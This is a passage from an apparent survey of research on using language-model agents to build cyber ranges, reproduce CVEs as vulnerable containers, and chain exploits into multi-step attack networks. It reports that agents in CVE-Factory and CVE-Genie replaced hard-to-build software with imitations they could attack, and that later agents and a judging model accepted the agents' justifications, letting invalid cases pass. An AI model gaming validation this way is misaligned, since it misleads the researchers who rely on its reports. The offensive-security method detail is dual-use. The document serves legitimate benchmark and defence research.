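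The AgentCyTE paper describes only one network in detail, which had 56 nodes. A person entered the settings, and AgentCyTE's conventional software generated the network from them in 5 seconds and started it in about 20 seconds. The settings called for five remotely exploitable flaws, but the published inventory lists only two vulnerable nodes. The paper explains how a participant could capture the flags but does not report that anyone did.

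A fix may also break something that used to work. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 231 faulty configurations for networks of 20 to 754 nodes. The models often introduced new faults while repairing old ones, and did worse on larger networks. A generator should therefore repeat every check after each revision, including those the previous version passed.

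Discarding a faulty file sometimes works better than having the model revise it. Kampakis, Rovai and colleagues (2026), in *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations*, had a model write networks for the NASim simulator. When they told it to correct a mistake and remember the corrected file as a good example, its later files had more subtle errors. They got better results by keeping one correct example in the prompt and discarding every file that failed. About 70% of files passed with this method, compared with 40% when the model filled in a template. At a 70% pass rate, a thousand accepted files would take about 1,430 attempts, which is a trivial amount of work for a simulator, so the pass rate matters much less than whether the check rejects the right files.

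### Setting up the machines

A specification can list the right hosts and still leave their software badly configured. In *Generation and Validation of Configuration Management Code for Cyber Range Environments*, Lee, Ismail and Roberts (2026) of Tennessee Tech had a model write instructions for SaltStack, a tool that uses one master machine to bring others into a stated condition, such as "this web server is installed and running". The model controls the master through an intermediary program, so a user can request changes to machines that are already on the range. A second model reviews the instructions.

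A reviewing model can notice that a file does not do what the user asked, which a syntax checker cannot. But it may make the same mistakes about SaltStack as the first model, and only running the instructions would expose those. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) warns that mistakes in such code can also open security holes. A hole that would endanger a company's business is an unintended solution to the exercise on a range, and the network may run normally despite it.

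Current models handle at least some of this work on the first try. *An Experimental Study on the Functional Correctness of Network Device Configurations* (2026) put routing instructions from three free chatbots into an emulated network and compared the resulting routes with a hand-built reference. ChatGPT's instructions worked fully, those from Google's Gemini came close, and those from Mistral's LeChat left routes out. The study used one predefined network and did not cover firewall rules, which the shop depends on.

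### Choosing from a stock of working parts

*ScenarioForge* (November 2026), by three members of the AgentCyTE team, gives the model less to write, asking it only to propose hosts, connections and goals. Conventional software then matches each proposal to a catalogue entry and rejects it if nothing fits, so an invented web server version never reaches the emulator. The catalogue held 294 ready-made containers with known flaws and 85 small programs that produce clues such as chat logs, login keys and recordings of network traffic. A model helped write those programs, but they run without one.

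A test on 50 requests compared ScenarioForge with direct generation. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 produced a file that CORE could build in only 4 cases. Another 35 files loaded without errors but contained no machines, so a check for error messages would miss the failure. Giving the model an example of the format raised the total to 28, and adding lists of permitted terms and container names raised it to 41. Within ScenarioForge, GPT-5.6 succeeded on all 50 requests, as did Qwen3.8, a much smaller open-weight model. GPT-5.6's failures when working alone apparently came more from gaps in its knowledge of CORE's format and parts than from difficulty designing a network.

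ScenarioForge also had the advantage of checking and repairing its files, while the model on its own got one attempt. GPT-5.6 used about 41,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per request within ScenarioForge, and about 3,200 on its own with the fullest instructions. With thirteen times as many tokens and CORE's error messages, the model alone might have closed much of the gap.

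A file that CORE can build may still fail when the machines start. Of the 100 networks designed inside ScenarioForge, 93 ran properly the first time. Most of the other seven needed a container that was incompatible with the test machine's processor, and all seven ran after the researchers substituted containers or tried again.

The researchers also assembled a separate collection of 226 scenarios with 5 to 27 nodes each, all of which deployed and passed their checks. Each took between 74 seconds and 12 minutes to process, so a thousand would take one computer between 20 hours and eight and a half days.

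| System | Model | Files or scenarios tested | Networks that ran | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCeR | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | at most 18 | none reported |
| AgentCyTE | Claude, GPT-4, GPT-OSS | 100 per model | 1, from settings entered by hand | none reported |
| ScenarioForge, 50 requests | GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8 | 100 | 93, then 100 after fixes | none reported |
| ScenarioForge, collection | various, assisting the designers | 226 | 226 | none on the known flaws |

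ScenarioForge is the only one of these systems to produce hundreds of scenarios, and its 226 are variations on 30 specifications. None of the systems has produced a thousand running networks. Still, Skandylas and Asplund's objection was already out of date when they published it in April 2026, because ARCeR had started real machines from English descriptions the year before. The only part of the objection that still holds is shown in the last column of the table.

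### Networks that run but hold no working attack

ScenarioForge checks that the vulnerable containers are running, that their ports are open and that the firewall blocks what it should, but it does not exploit the vulnerabilities. Of the 867 steps in the collection, 457 depend on a known vulnerability, and ScenarioForge leaves those for a participant or an attack program to carry out. At least one such step appears in 181 of the 226 scenarios (80%), so nobody has shown that the whole attack route works in those scenarios.

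Results from Jiang and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters. Their system builds ranges from flaws it has already exploited individually, and it discards combinations that look incompatible. Even so, only 1,148 of the 1,840 ranges it deployed passed a complete attack. This 38% failure rate may not carry over to ScenarioForge, whose scenarios often require less movement between hosts, but the rate there is unlikely to be close to zero.

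*Builder + Validator Design*, the design document for the open-source generator open-range, contains an example of a broken attack route. A company's website leaks the password of a service account, and the reference attack uses it to query an internal database directly from the attacker's machine. The password is correct and the database is running, but the firewall rules let outsiders reach only the outward-facing zone, so the attacker would have to send the query through the web server. open-range's list of checks includes running the reference attack and confirming that the attacker cannot reach internal hosts directly. This scenario cannot pass both checks, yet the document's sample log, presumably an illustration, shows it passing.

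A network generated for a simulator can also be impossible to solve. Kampakis and colleagues print one of the networks they generated for the simulator NASim, in which the attacker has two targets. One is a Linux machine where the attacker can get an ordinary user's access, but the only listed way to gain full control works on Windows. NASim counts a target as captured only when the attacker has full control, so the network as printed has no solution. The network also has IIS, a web server for Windows, on the Linux machine, and it connects some subnetworks without the matching firewall entries that NASim requires.

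The results for that network fit this reading. A reinforcement learner that worked through NASim itself never reached the goal, while an attack script written by a language model succeeded in all 1,000 runs. The prompt asked for a script that would both emulate the network and attack it, so the script may have applied looser rules than NASim's. If a model writes both the network and the test, the same mistake can appear in both and let the attack succeed when it should fail.

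### The same few designs

Without guidance, a model is likely to repeat familiar designs, such as a website with a database flaw or a server with a weak password. open-range tries to prevent this by telling the model which vulnerability types it used in the last three scenarios and which points of attack it used in the last five. This stops immediate repeats, but a model could still avoid the last three vulnerability types indefinitely by cycling through only four of the eight in open-range's example.

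The methods that make files valid can also make them similar. Kampakis and colleagues got their best pass rate by having the model adapt a correct example, and AgentCyTE did best on small edits to an existing network. In both cases the model starts from a design that a person has already approved, and small changes are the safest. ScenarioForge's catalogue also limits variety, because a model can only use flaws that someone has packaged. Half of its 226 scenarios have exactly four steps, and its vulnerable software is heavily weighted towards web applications and data stores.

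How much this reduces a collection's value depends on how one measures variety. But a designer can easily counter some of it by choosing the layout, the number of steps and the types of flaw at random, then having the model invent a company in which they make sense.

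## Producing vulnerable machines in quantity

ScenarioForge and the rule-based generators can use only flaws that someone has already packaged, and packaging them by hand is slow. Researchers have tried to automate the work by having language models rebuild real flaws from public records, repackage old competition puzzles, or write new applications that contain flaws.

### From a catalogue entry to a working target

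CVE entries are meant to show administrators what to update, so they rarely include the vulnerable code, setup instructions or a working exploit. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) prints the entry for a WordPress plugin that displays customer testimonials. The entry lists no vendor, describes the flaw in two sentences and links to one web page. To make a target from it, someone has to find the old version of the plugin, install it on a working WordPress site, connect a database and write a test for the flaw.

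CVE-Genie divides this work among several agents. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a flaw that crashes sqlparse, a Python library for reading database queries, when its input is nested too deeply.

1. A program downloads the last vulnerable version, the patch and any published advisory. A model condenses them into notes.
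2. One agent reads the project's files and states what a finished installation should look like. Another agent installs the software.
3. An agent writes an exploit, or adapts a published one, and runs it.
4. An agent writes a verifier, which runs the exploit and prints a flag only if the exploit worked.

A separate model reviews the installation, the exploit and the verifier, and can send any of them back. The first verifier for sqlparse only searched the output for the name of the expected error, so a fake exploit that printed that name would have passed. After the review, the verifier also confirmed that the installed version was vulnerable and that the error arose inside the library's own code. Some flaws cause no error, so the verifier looks for their effects instead. For a flaw that lets strangers delete data, the verifier creates a record, runs the exploit and confirms that the record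 is gone.

CVE-Genie reproduced 428 (51%) of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.44. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, nearly ten hours per flaw.

### Comparing the vulnerable and repaired versions

If an exploit works equally well on the repaired software, it isn't using the recorded flaw. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares C and C++ programs before and after the fix. Its pipeline compiles each program with a sanitizer, a tool that reports when the program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. One agent builds the program, another finds or writes an input that triggers the flaw, and a third isolates the fix. The pipeline accepts a case if the sanitizer reports an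 error before the fix and none after it.

Most public records were unusable. SEC-bench started with 38,201, of which 4,836 had enough documentation and 898 became candidates. The agents built 82% of the candidates, triggered the flaw in 39% of those they built, and produced a working fix for 69% of those they triggered. This left 200 cases, at an average cost of $0.87 each. Five projects supplied 132 of them, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests.

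Triggering the flaw was the hardest step, and a generator can skip it by starting from bugs that come with a triggering input. Google's OSS-Fuzz service feeds huge numbers of odd inputs to open-source programs and records the inputs that expose bugs. CyberGym, a benchmark built from these records, has 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 projects.

Its successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), requires an agent to find a flaw, trigger it and repair it without breaking the program. To build each task, the researchers search the project's history for the change that stopped the input from triggering the flaw, then rebuild the versions on either side of that change. An agent finds and runs the developers' own tests, and a human expert checks the result. The first stage discarded about half of the records, leaving 1,400. Later stages cut these to about 1,200, then 800, and finally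 615, after the expert rejected 26% of those that reached the last stage. The pipeline has since brought the total to 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects.

### When the model builds an imitation

Comparing a vulnerable version of a program with a repaired one does not show whether either is the real software. When installation fails, a model sometimes writes a small imitation of the program and attacks that instead. If it writes both a flawed imitation and a repaired one, the pair passes the comparison. During CVE-Genie's development, feedback from the reviewing model corrected minor mistakes, but imitations persisted even after five rounds.

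CVE-Factory has more safeguards against this. The agent that builds the container cannot see the tests, so it cannot tailor the software to them. One test checks that the software works normally, and another checks that the flaw is absent. Before the fix, the software must pass the first test and fail the second, and after the fix it must pass both. The package includes a reference fix rather than a reference attack because agents in CVE-Factory's tasks have to repair software. The second test should still attack the running program.

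CVE-Factory reported success on 499 of 554 recent CVEs. Luo and colleagues inspected these by hand and rejected 187, leaving 312, or 56% of the CVEs attempted. Of the rejected cases, 94 used imitation software, including 42 for which the original was unavailable. In another 51, the test searched the source code for suspicious text instead of attacking the running program, and in 24 the environment revealed the fix.

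CVE-Factory reports a success rate of 66.2%, which excludes cases that the researchers consider impossible to reproduce. The rate matches a total of 471 CVEs, after excluding 42 whose software was unavailable, 6 that failed because of problems such as network timeouts, and 35 whose test results CVE-Factory's own script could not read. Those 35 could have been reproduced with a better script, and counting them as failures lowers the rate to 62%.

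Many of the imitations began when the first agent decided that the real program was too complicated to build. The later agents accepted this decision, and the final checker sometimes defended it. A separate judging model initially passed 16 bad cases out of 70 because it also accepted the agents' justifications. After the researchers gave it a list of specific faults to look for and told it to ignore those justifications, it agreed with human reviewers on all 500 cases. If it does as well on new cases, human inspection will no longer limit how many flaws a group can reproduce.

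Dividing the work among several agents also helps. On a sample of 31 CVEs, a single agent reproduced none, while CVE-Genie reproduced 48% and CVE-Factory 90%. CVE-Factory takes an average of 48 minutes per attempt. With 20 attempts running in parallel and 56% of attempts producing a usable target, it would produce a thousand targets in about three days.

Software with several components has become easier to rebuild. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that agents could reproduce simple flaws in libraries but consistently failed on services with several components. CVE-Factory succeeded slightly more often on targets with two containers than on those with one, because most two-container targets are a web application and its database, a standard arrangement. Its success rate fell with three or four containers.

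### What a reproduced flaw gives the attacker

The sqlparse flaw only crashes a program, so it would be useless as a link in an attack chain. In SEC-bench and CyberGym, any input that triggers a memory error counts as a success, but using such an error to take control of the machine is a separate task that may be much harder. Most of these thousands of reproduced flaws therefore could not be used in a chain without further work.

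CVE-Factory's output is more promising because it includes many flaws in web applications, and RangeFactory reuses some of the environments as parts of networks. But only some of the flaws in CVE-Factory's output give an attacker a foothold. In a benchmark of 190 tasks that the researchers made from their verified cases, roughly a sixth of the labels are flaw types that usually let an attacker run code on a server, such as command injection and unrestricted file upload. The most common type is cross-site scripting, which generally requires another user to open an affected page, so a scenario would need a simulated user.

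Real software also contains flaws that the generator has no record of. On the 920 tasks in CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.4 found and repaired some flaw 65.9% of the time but removed the recorded flaw only 22.2% of the time, so about two thirds of its successes involved a different flaw. If a generator placed this software in a network, it might miss several routes when calculating what an attacker could reach.

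### Repackaging competition puzzles

Capture-the-flag puzzles are easier to turn into targets because they come with a deliberate flaw and a flag. But competition servers usually shut down after the event, and public archives often keep the files without the set-up needed to run them. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 658 puzzles from an archive run by pwn.college, a teaching project at Arizona State University. The puzzles come from 50 competitions between 2011 and 2025. A model decides whether each puzzle needs a server and writes the container files, following instructions for that category of puzzle. The researchers report that this takes half a second per container on average, whereas an experienced person can need up to an hour.

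In three runs of the whole process, 650 of the 658 puzzles started and answered on the expected network port every time. A tenth of the puzzles were also tried by hand. The automated check shows that a service is running but not that a player can obtain the flag. Two models solved 274 of the puzzles, which is better evidence that those puzzles work. The other 384 may be difficult or broken, and the results don't show which.

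One experiment suggests that some of the puzzles were broken. The researchers rebuilt the containers for each attempt with different port numbers, file locations and irrelevant extra code. Over four attempts per puzzle, the number that DeepSeek's V3 model solved rose from 156 to 217. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this partly to more varied exploration, but also note that a new configuration may remove a set-up mistake that blocked earlier attempts. If that explains much of the gain, dozens of puzzles had passed the automated check even though their set-up made them impossible to solve.

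### Applications written with flaws in them

A model that writes the vulnerable application itself isn't limited to flaws that people have already found or invented, as a generator that relies on old records and puzzles is. The Inspect Evals catalogue entry *TarantuBench* describes a collection of generated web applications that agents attack by sending web requests. Each application hides a flag. The first version had 100 applications, and the model had considerable freedom in designing them. The second, released in August 2026, has 10,000. Using the same method would have multiplied the cost by a hundred, so the developer set more of each application's structure in advance and left less for the model to write.

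The 10,000 applications cover about 2,400 combinations of techniques, or roughly four per combination. If those four are about equally hard for a given model, the number of separate draws (*k* in the variance formula) is closer to 2,400 than to 10,000, which is still far more than precise scores require. A more serious limitation is that every application has a single flaw and uses the same web framework. The developer has verified that the applications are exploitable and added checks for unintended solutions, but had no budget to compare models' scores with their scores on other benchmarks.

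AutoBaxBuilder (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) is a more elaborate system that tests whether models write secure code, and it creates vulnerable applications along the way. In the evaluated version, GPT-5 invents a web service and writes its specification, and four models each write a program to match. GPT-5 then writes tests of the service's ordinary functions, looks for weaknesses in the four programs, and writes an exploit for each weakness. Finally, it edits one of the programs to add or remove the weakness. AutoBaxBuilder keeps the exploit only if it works on the vulnerable version and fails on the safe one.

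GPT-5 makes this last edit from a description of the weakness, without seeing the exploit. If it saw the exploit, it could block that one without fixing the weakness, and the pair would make a bad test look valid. In a manual audit, 1 of 71 exploits was unsound. Exploits that overload a server were also often spurious, so the researchers left them out of their main results. Each task took about two hours and $3.90 to generate, plus 15 minutes of human checking, compared with about three hours to build one by hand.

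Scenario generators may not need to plant flaws. On the 40 tasks that AutoBaxBuilder generated, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote a working program 83% of the time, but a working and secure one only 36% of the time. So more than half of its working programs had a flaw for which an exploit already existed. A generator could save these programs as vulnerable hosts, and their flaws would be natural mistakes of the kind found in AI-written software. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a generator can keep using an older model.

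| System | Starting material | Attempted | Kept | Evidence for the targets kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Genie | public CVEs | 841 | 428 | an exploit and a verifier |
| SEC-bench | memory flaws in C and C++ | 898 | 200 | an error before the fix and none after |
| CVE-Factory | recent CVEs | 554 | 312 | tests before and after the fix, plus human inspection |
| CyberGym-E2E, first release | crashes found by OSS-Fuzz | about 2,800 | 615 | the same comparison, plus expert review of the developers' tests |
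| CTF-Dojo | old puzzles | 658 | 650 | the service answers; models solved 274 |
| AutoBaxBuilder | none | not stated | 40 | exploits that separate vulnerable and safe versions |
| TarantuBench | none | not stated | 10,000 | the developer verified that they are exploitable |

### Training on generated targets

Researchers also use these targets to train agents. They save trajectories, or records of an agent's commands and the results, and fine-tune a model by training it further to imitate them. From CTF-Dojo, they kept at most two successful attempts per puzzle, 486 trajectories in total. Training on these raised the average score of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model, from 22.0% to 31.9% across three other puzzle collections. On Cybench, which draws on professional competitions, its score rose from 5% to 17.5%, equivalent to 7 of the 40 puzzles instead of 2.

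The same research group also generated trajectories without running any machines. In *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one model plays a contestant and another imitates the computer's terminal. The second model is given a published solution to the puzzle. It generates a plausible result for each command and offers a hint if the contestant gets stuck. Training on 9,464 of these trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's average to 33.4%.

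That is only 1.5 percentage points more than CTF-Dojo achieved with about a twentieth as many trajectories, which suggests that real output makes each trajectory more useful. But the model clearly learned something from the invented trajectories, so some false output is acceptable in training. Testing requires real output, because an attack that succeeds in an imaginary terminal may fail on a real machine. Cyber-Zero therefore provides more training data but no new vulnerable machines.

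Training on CVE-Factory's repair tasks produced larger gains. After training on about 4,000 trajectories from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3-32B improved from 5.3% to 35.8% on the benchmark made by the same pipeline. It also improved from 5.7% to 23.6% on PatchEval, a more independent set of repair tasks built by security experts. Another copy of the model reached 14.6% on PatchEval after training on the same number of trajectories from general command-line tasks. About half of the PatchEval improvement therefore seems to come from practice with a terminal rather than from anything specific to security. These scores measure repair, so they don't show how much better the model became at attacking.

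AI developers now include such tasks in the training of general-purpose models. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), by Shanghai AI Laboratory and several partners, describes a 320-billion-parameter model for general-purpose and scientific tasks. In its security tasks, the model must either trigger a known vulnerability or use one to capture a flag. The developers collect records from vulnerability databases, software companies and security advisories for software ranging from web applications to the Linux kernel. Agents then identify the exact versions before and after each fix.

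To be accepted, an environment must pass much the same comparison as in SEC-bench, and normal inputs must also work in both versions. This rules out cases where the attack fails on the repaired version only because the program did not start. The model writes its attack in one container, the target runs in another, and the grading program is kept where the model cannot reach it. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* gives no number or cost for these environments. The developers used them alongside tasks in web search, coding and office work, which suggests that generated security tasks are becoming a normal part of training.

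### Realism, novelty and contamination

Rebuilt CVEs are the most realistic targets. Their flaws are real mistakes, often in large programs. The median project in CyberGym-E2E has about 613,000 lines of code. But the flaws are public, and usually the fixes are too, and studies disagree about how much this helps the models. Luo and colleagues found that nearly all models did worse on flaws published after the model's release. They think this is mainly because the models knew the older programs better, not because they had memorised the fixes. Qwen3-Coder, for example, made its first successful edit after about 6 steps on older flaws and 10 on newer ones.

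Shi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between models' scores on flaws disclosed before and after their training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 19.4% on the earlier flaws and 18.8% on the later ones. GPT-5.2-Codex fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, a large drop that could still be due to chance. The results don't rule out a moderate advantage on older flaws, at least for some models. Using only recent CVEs is a sensible precaution, though the set needs replacing with each new generation of models.

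Competition puzzles are the most exposed to contamination. CTF-Dojo roughly measures how much a known solution helps by giving models published solutions as hints, with the flags removed. Only 150 of the 658 puzzles had a matching solution, yet the models solved an average of 49 more puzzles with the hints than without, equal to about a third of the number that had hints. A model that had only partly memorized a solution in training would presumably gain less. Changing port numbers and file locations does not protect against contamination, because the method of attack stays the same.

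Newly written applications are the least likely to appear in training data, but also the least realistic. A model might also do better on tasks it helped write. Von Arx and colleagues tested for this by generating another 40 tasks with different models, and found no consistent advantage. Models also ranked in nearly the same order on both sets. But both sets test secure coding, so the results may not carry over to attacks.

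Recent CVEs that provide a foothold are probably the best components for a network meant to test attackers, and newly written applications can fill the gaps. Both can become less useful as tests if developers train models on a generator's output. A model trained on thousands of TarantuBench applications might learn where that generator tends to put flaws, and would then score well on new applications from the same generator.

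## Joining vulnerable machines into multi-step attacks

Connecting several vulnerable machines rarely produces a network that anyone can attack from end to end. Jiang and colleagues built 200 networks with three vulnerable machines each, picking the flaws at random from a collection that an agent had already exploited one by one. 177 of the networks started correctly, but the agent completed the whole attack on only 8.

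Each compromise in an attack chain must give the attacker what the next exploit requires. Suppose the flaw in the online shop's web server only lets an attacker read files. The attacker cannot run a program there, so they cannot send anything to the application server behind it, however vulnerable that server is.

A chain also has runtime dependencies, the conditions an exploit needs to work from its new position. Many exploits make the victim's machine open a connection back to the attacker, who then sends commands through it. This works in a laboratory with only two machines. In the shop, a firewall may stop the application server from contacting the outside world, so the same exploit triggers the flaw but the attacker gains nothing. An exploit may also need a program that is on the attacker's own computer but not on the compromised web server.

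Testing the machines one at a time reveals neither problem, and testing every combination takes too long. RangeFactory's collection eventually held 239 flaws, which could fill three positions in about 13.5 million ways. One test took 16.2 minutes on average, so a single worker would need more than 400 years to test them all. RangeFactory therefore predicts which combinations will work and tests only those.

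### What the public records leave out

Entries in the CVE catalogue, the obvious source for such predictions, rarely contain the necessary facts. *CVE2AP* (2026), a paper on deriving attack paths from these entries, points out that they leave the attacker's actions and the dependencies between those actions implicit. Its example is an entry for a flaw in the logging program Logback, which an attacker can use to disrupt a service by sending "poisoned data". The entry doesn't indicate where the attacker must be or what access they need.

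*CVE representation to build attack positions graphs* (Poisson, Viet Triem Tong and colleagues, 2023) explains that the structured data attached to each entry help only a little. For a flaw in a tool for managing Linux machines, for example, the data show that the attacker needs an ordinary account on the same machine, but not whose account the attacker controls afterwards. Labels on published exploits are unreliable too. Two exploits in Metasploit, a widely used collection, both give full control of the machine according to their documentation, but only one is labelled "Privileged".

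Poisson and colleagues propose running the exploit and recording where an attacker can launch it from and what position it gives them. They describe a position as a machine and a user account on it. A researcher sets up a vulnerable machine and first launches the exploit from an unrelated machine and account. If that fails, the researcher tries more favourable positions, such as another machine in the same Windows domain, and finally the vulnerable machine itself. Once the exploit succeeds, the researcher runs a simple command to see which account the attacker now controls.

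One worked example has two machines and three flaws. The first flaw gives an outsider an ordinary account on machine 1, and the second turns that account into full control of the machine. The third flaw, on machine 2, requires an account on the code-hosting application that runs there. Neither of the other flaws provides one, so the attack succeeds only if the attacker finds a user's password on machine 1. A generator with complete information about the three flaws can still produce a broken chain by omitting that password.

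### Attacking each flaw alone

RangeFactory automates much the same procedure with language-model agents. Its vulnerable machines come from CVE-Factory and from Vulhub, a public collection of ready-made vulnerable containers. Jiang and colleagues kept the machines that offered a network service and had a flaw whose effect a program could check over the network. After removing duplicates, they had 257.

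An agent first attacks each machine separately, using public information about its flaw. A separate program judges success by checking a hidden objective, such as whether the agent retrieved a marker planted on the machine. After a successful attack, the agent writes a guide that lists the steps, the tools and files they need, and any login or return connection the attack depended on. The guide uses placeholders for addresses so that the procedure can be reused on another network.

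A second agent continues from the foothold and tests what else the attacker can do. RangeFactory recognises six capabilities: running commands, reading files, writing files, sending traffic from the host's own networks, obtaining a password or similar credential, and logging in with one. To test whether the attacker can send traffic, the agent makes the compromised host contact a chosen address and checks whether the traffic arrives. RangeFactory also stores capabilities that the agent only inferred or found described in the documentation, but it builds chains only from tested ones.

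The results go into a reusable unit, which Jiang and colleagues call a CVE Capability Atom. It contains the vulnerable machine, the guide, any files the exploit uses, the access the exploit requires, the capabilities it gives the attacker, and the account that holds those capabilities. The agents produced 239 units from the 257 machines (93%). The other 18 failed because build files were missing or the flaw did not reproduce reliably. The units cover 122 products, with flaws disclosed between 2010 and 2026.

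In Skandylas and Asplund's generator, a person writes the corresponding record. If the record wrongly lists a flaw as letting the attacker run commands, every chain built on it is broken. RangeFactory would find the mistake when the second agent tried to use the flaw to run a command.

### Filling the slots of a network

Another agent turns public descriptions of company networks into templates. Each template specifies the layers of the network, the permitted traffic between them, the attacker's objectives and the ordinary machines that surround the vulnerable ones. It also has one slot in each layer for a vulnerable machine. A program called the Composer fills these slots, starting with the outermost layer and working inwards.

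The Composer keeps track of the attacker's state, written Σ, which consists of the hosts they control, the capabilities they have there, the credentials they have found and the services they can reach. Unit *a* can fill slot *s* if

Compatible(*s*, *a*, Σ) = *V*(*a*) ∧ *S*(*s*, *a*) ∧ *D*(*s*, Σ) ∧ (Σ ⊨ *P*(*a*, *s*)) ∧ *O*(*s*, *a*) ∧ *U*(*s*, *a*)

is true. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means "satisfies". The six conditions are:

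- *V*(*a*): an agent has successfully attacked the unit's machine by itself.
- *S*(*s*, *a*): the unit offers the kind of service that the slot calls for.
- *D*(*s*, Σ): the Composer has already filled the slots that this one depends on.
- Σ ⊨ *P*(*a*, *s*): the attacker's state meets the exploit's preconditions *P*, which may include a capability, a particular account, a credential or a position on the network.
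- *O*(*s*, *a*): the unit's tested capabilities include everything that the slot must supply to later ones.
- *U*(*s*, *a*): the template allows the runtime requirements that the guide lists, as far as anyone can judge them before deployment.

When the Composer accepts a unit, it adds the unit's capabilities to Σ. It also applies a fixed rule that an attacker who can run commands on a host as some user can read any file that user can read and send traffic to any network connected to that host. The rule does not add passwords, so the attacker gets one only if the template has put it where the compromised account can read it.

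Suppose that the template is the online shop, with slots for the web server, the application server and the database, and that the library holds five fictional units:

| Unit | Slot | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Runtime requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | web server | access from outside | reading files | none |
| W2 | web server | access from outside | running commands | none |
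| A1 | application server | a foothold that can send it traffic | running commands, reading stored passwords | none |
| D1 | database | a foothold that can send it traffic | running commands | the database must connect to an outside address |
| D2 | database | a foothold that can send it traffic, and a database password | reading customer records | none |

The Composer tries W1 first. It fits the web server's slot, and Σ now includes reading files on the web server. The Composer tries A1 in the second slot but rejects it, because the attacker cannot send traffic from the web server and Σ therefore does not satisfy *P*. No other unit fits the second slot, so the Composer goes back and replaces W1 with W2. The attacker can now run commands on the web server and therefore send traffic to the application server, so the Composer accepts A1.

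The template stores the database password on the application server, where the compromised account can read it, so Σ now includes the password. D1 passes every condition for the last slot except *U*. The attacker can reach the database and trigger the flaw, but the shop's firewall blocks the outbound connection that the exploit needs from the database. D2 passes all six conditions, so W2, A1 and D2 form a candidate chain, which RangeFactory can deploy. If the Composer had checked only capabilities, it would also have accepted D1, and the resulting network would have started normally but had no working route to the customer records.

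The real Composer never uses the same flaw twice in a chain. When it finds more chains than the researchers have time to test, it gives priority to those with units and background machines that earlier chains have not used. It examined 23,789 proposals and rejected 21,949 (92.3%), leaving 1,840 candidate networks. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a roughly thirteenfold reduction in the number of networks to deploy. The true reduction is probably smaller, because a proposal can be a partly filled chain that nobody would have deployed anyway.

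### Running the whole attack

A chain that satisfies all six conditions may still fail on real machines. For instance, an exploit may depend on some network behaviour that the guide never mentioned because the original laboratory already had it. So RangeFactory deploys and attacks every candidate chain. It first checks that the machines are running and that traffic can flow along the intended path. An agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro then receives the guides for all three flaws and has up to 300 turns and one hour to adapt them to the new network. Each vulnerable machine has its own hidden objective, and the agent must complete the objectives in order.

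The agent succeeded on 1,148 of the 1,840 candidates, or 62.4%. These networks contain 287 different attack chains, each in four network sizes with about 7, 12, 31 and 50 visible machines. The additional machines give an attacker more to search through but play no part in the chain.

In the variance formula given earlier, *k* is at most 287, because four sizes of one network are not separate draws. The chains also overlap, since they use 213 of the units and each of those appears in about four chains on average. A model that cannot exploit one particular flaw will therefore tend to fail on several chains.

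The counts also imply that no chain passed in some sizes and failed in others. That would be surprising if the four tests were independent, because the agent often succeeds on a second attempt after failing the first. Jiang and colleagues may have discarded chains that passed in only some sizes, in which case the agent's true success rate was slightly above 62.4%.

At 16.2 minutes per candidate, the first round of deployment and attack took 1,840 × 16.2 = 29,808 minutes, or 496.8 hours. One worker would need almost 21 days, and twenty working in parallel would need about 25 hours. The total is equivalent to 26 minutes per accepted network and 104 minutes per distinct chain. These figures exclude the attacks on individual flaws, which happen only once per flaw, and any repeated attempts after the first round. They also exclude the time people spent defining the capabilities, writing the programs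 that check objectives, and choosing the reference networks. Jiang and colleagues did not record those hours, so nobody can calculate the full saving over building the networks by hand. Once that work is finished, adding another network takes only machine time.

### Which information improves the chains

Jiang and colleagues compared the full method with three simpler ones, giving each 200 proposals from the same library and templates. Random choice ignores what the flaws do, metadata matching uses the descriptions of the flaws and services, and capability matching uses the tested capabilities. The full method uses the tested capabilities and also checks the runtime requirements in the guides.

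| Method | Networks attacked from end to end | Networks that deployed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.0% | 88.5% |
| Metadata matching | 13.5% | 91.0% |
| Capability matching | 43.5% | 94.0% |
| Full method | 60.0% | 95.0% |

Replacing descriptions with tested capabilities brought the largest improvement, more than tripling the success rate. The gaps and contradictions that Poisson and colleagues found in the public records probably explain much of this gain. Checking runtime requirements added another 16.5 percentage points. With 200 networks per method, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

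The share of networks that deployed correctly barely differs between the methods, so it is a poor guide to whether an attack works. Even with the full method, 70 of the 190 networks that deployed correctly had no demonstrated attack. Checks like ScenarioForge's would catch few of these failures.

The comparison also gives a first measurement of how often a network that should be solvable, judging by recorded capabilities, is solvable on real machines. Skandylas and Asplund left this question open. Their generator relies on recorded capabilities, as capability matching does, and if its networks behaved like RangeFactory's, fewer than half would pass. The real rate could differ, since their networks use a few familiar programs that one team could test thoroughly, but it is unlikely to be near the 100% that their proof gives for simulated networks.

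### Diagnosing failures and remembering conflicts

The agent completed the attack at its first attempt on only 89 of the 190 correctly deployed networks from the full method. Another agent then examined the record of each of the 101 failures and the state of the machines to find which step had failed and why. It attributed 77 failures to how the attacking agent had carried out the attack and 24 to real conflicts between a flaw and the network around it.

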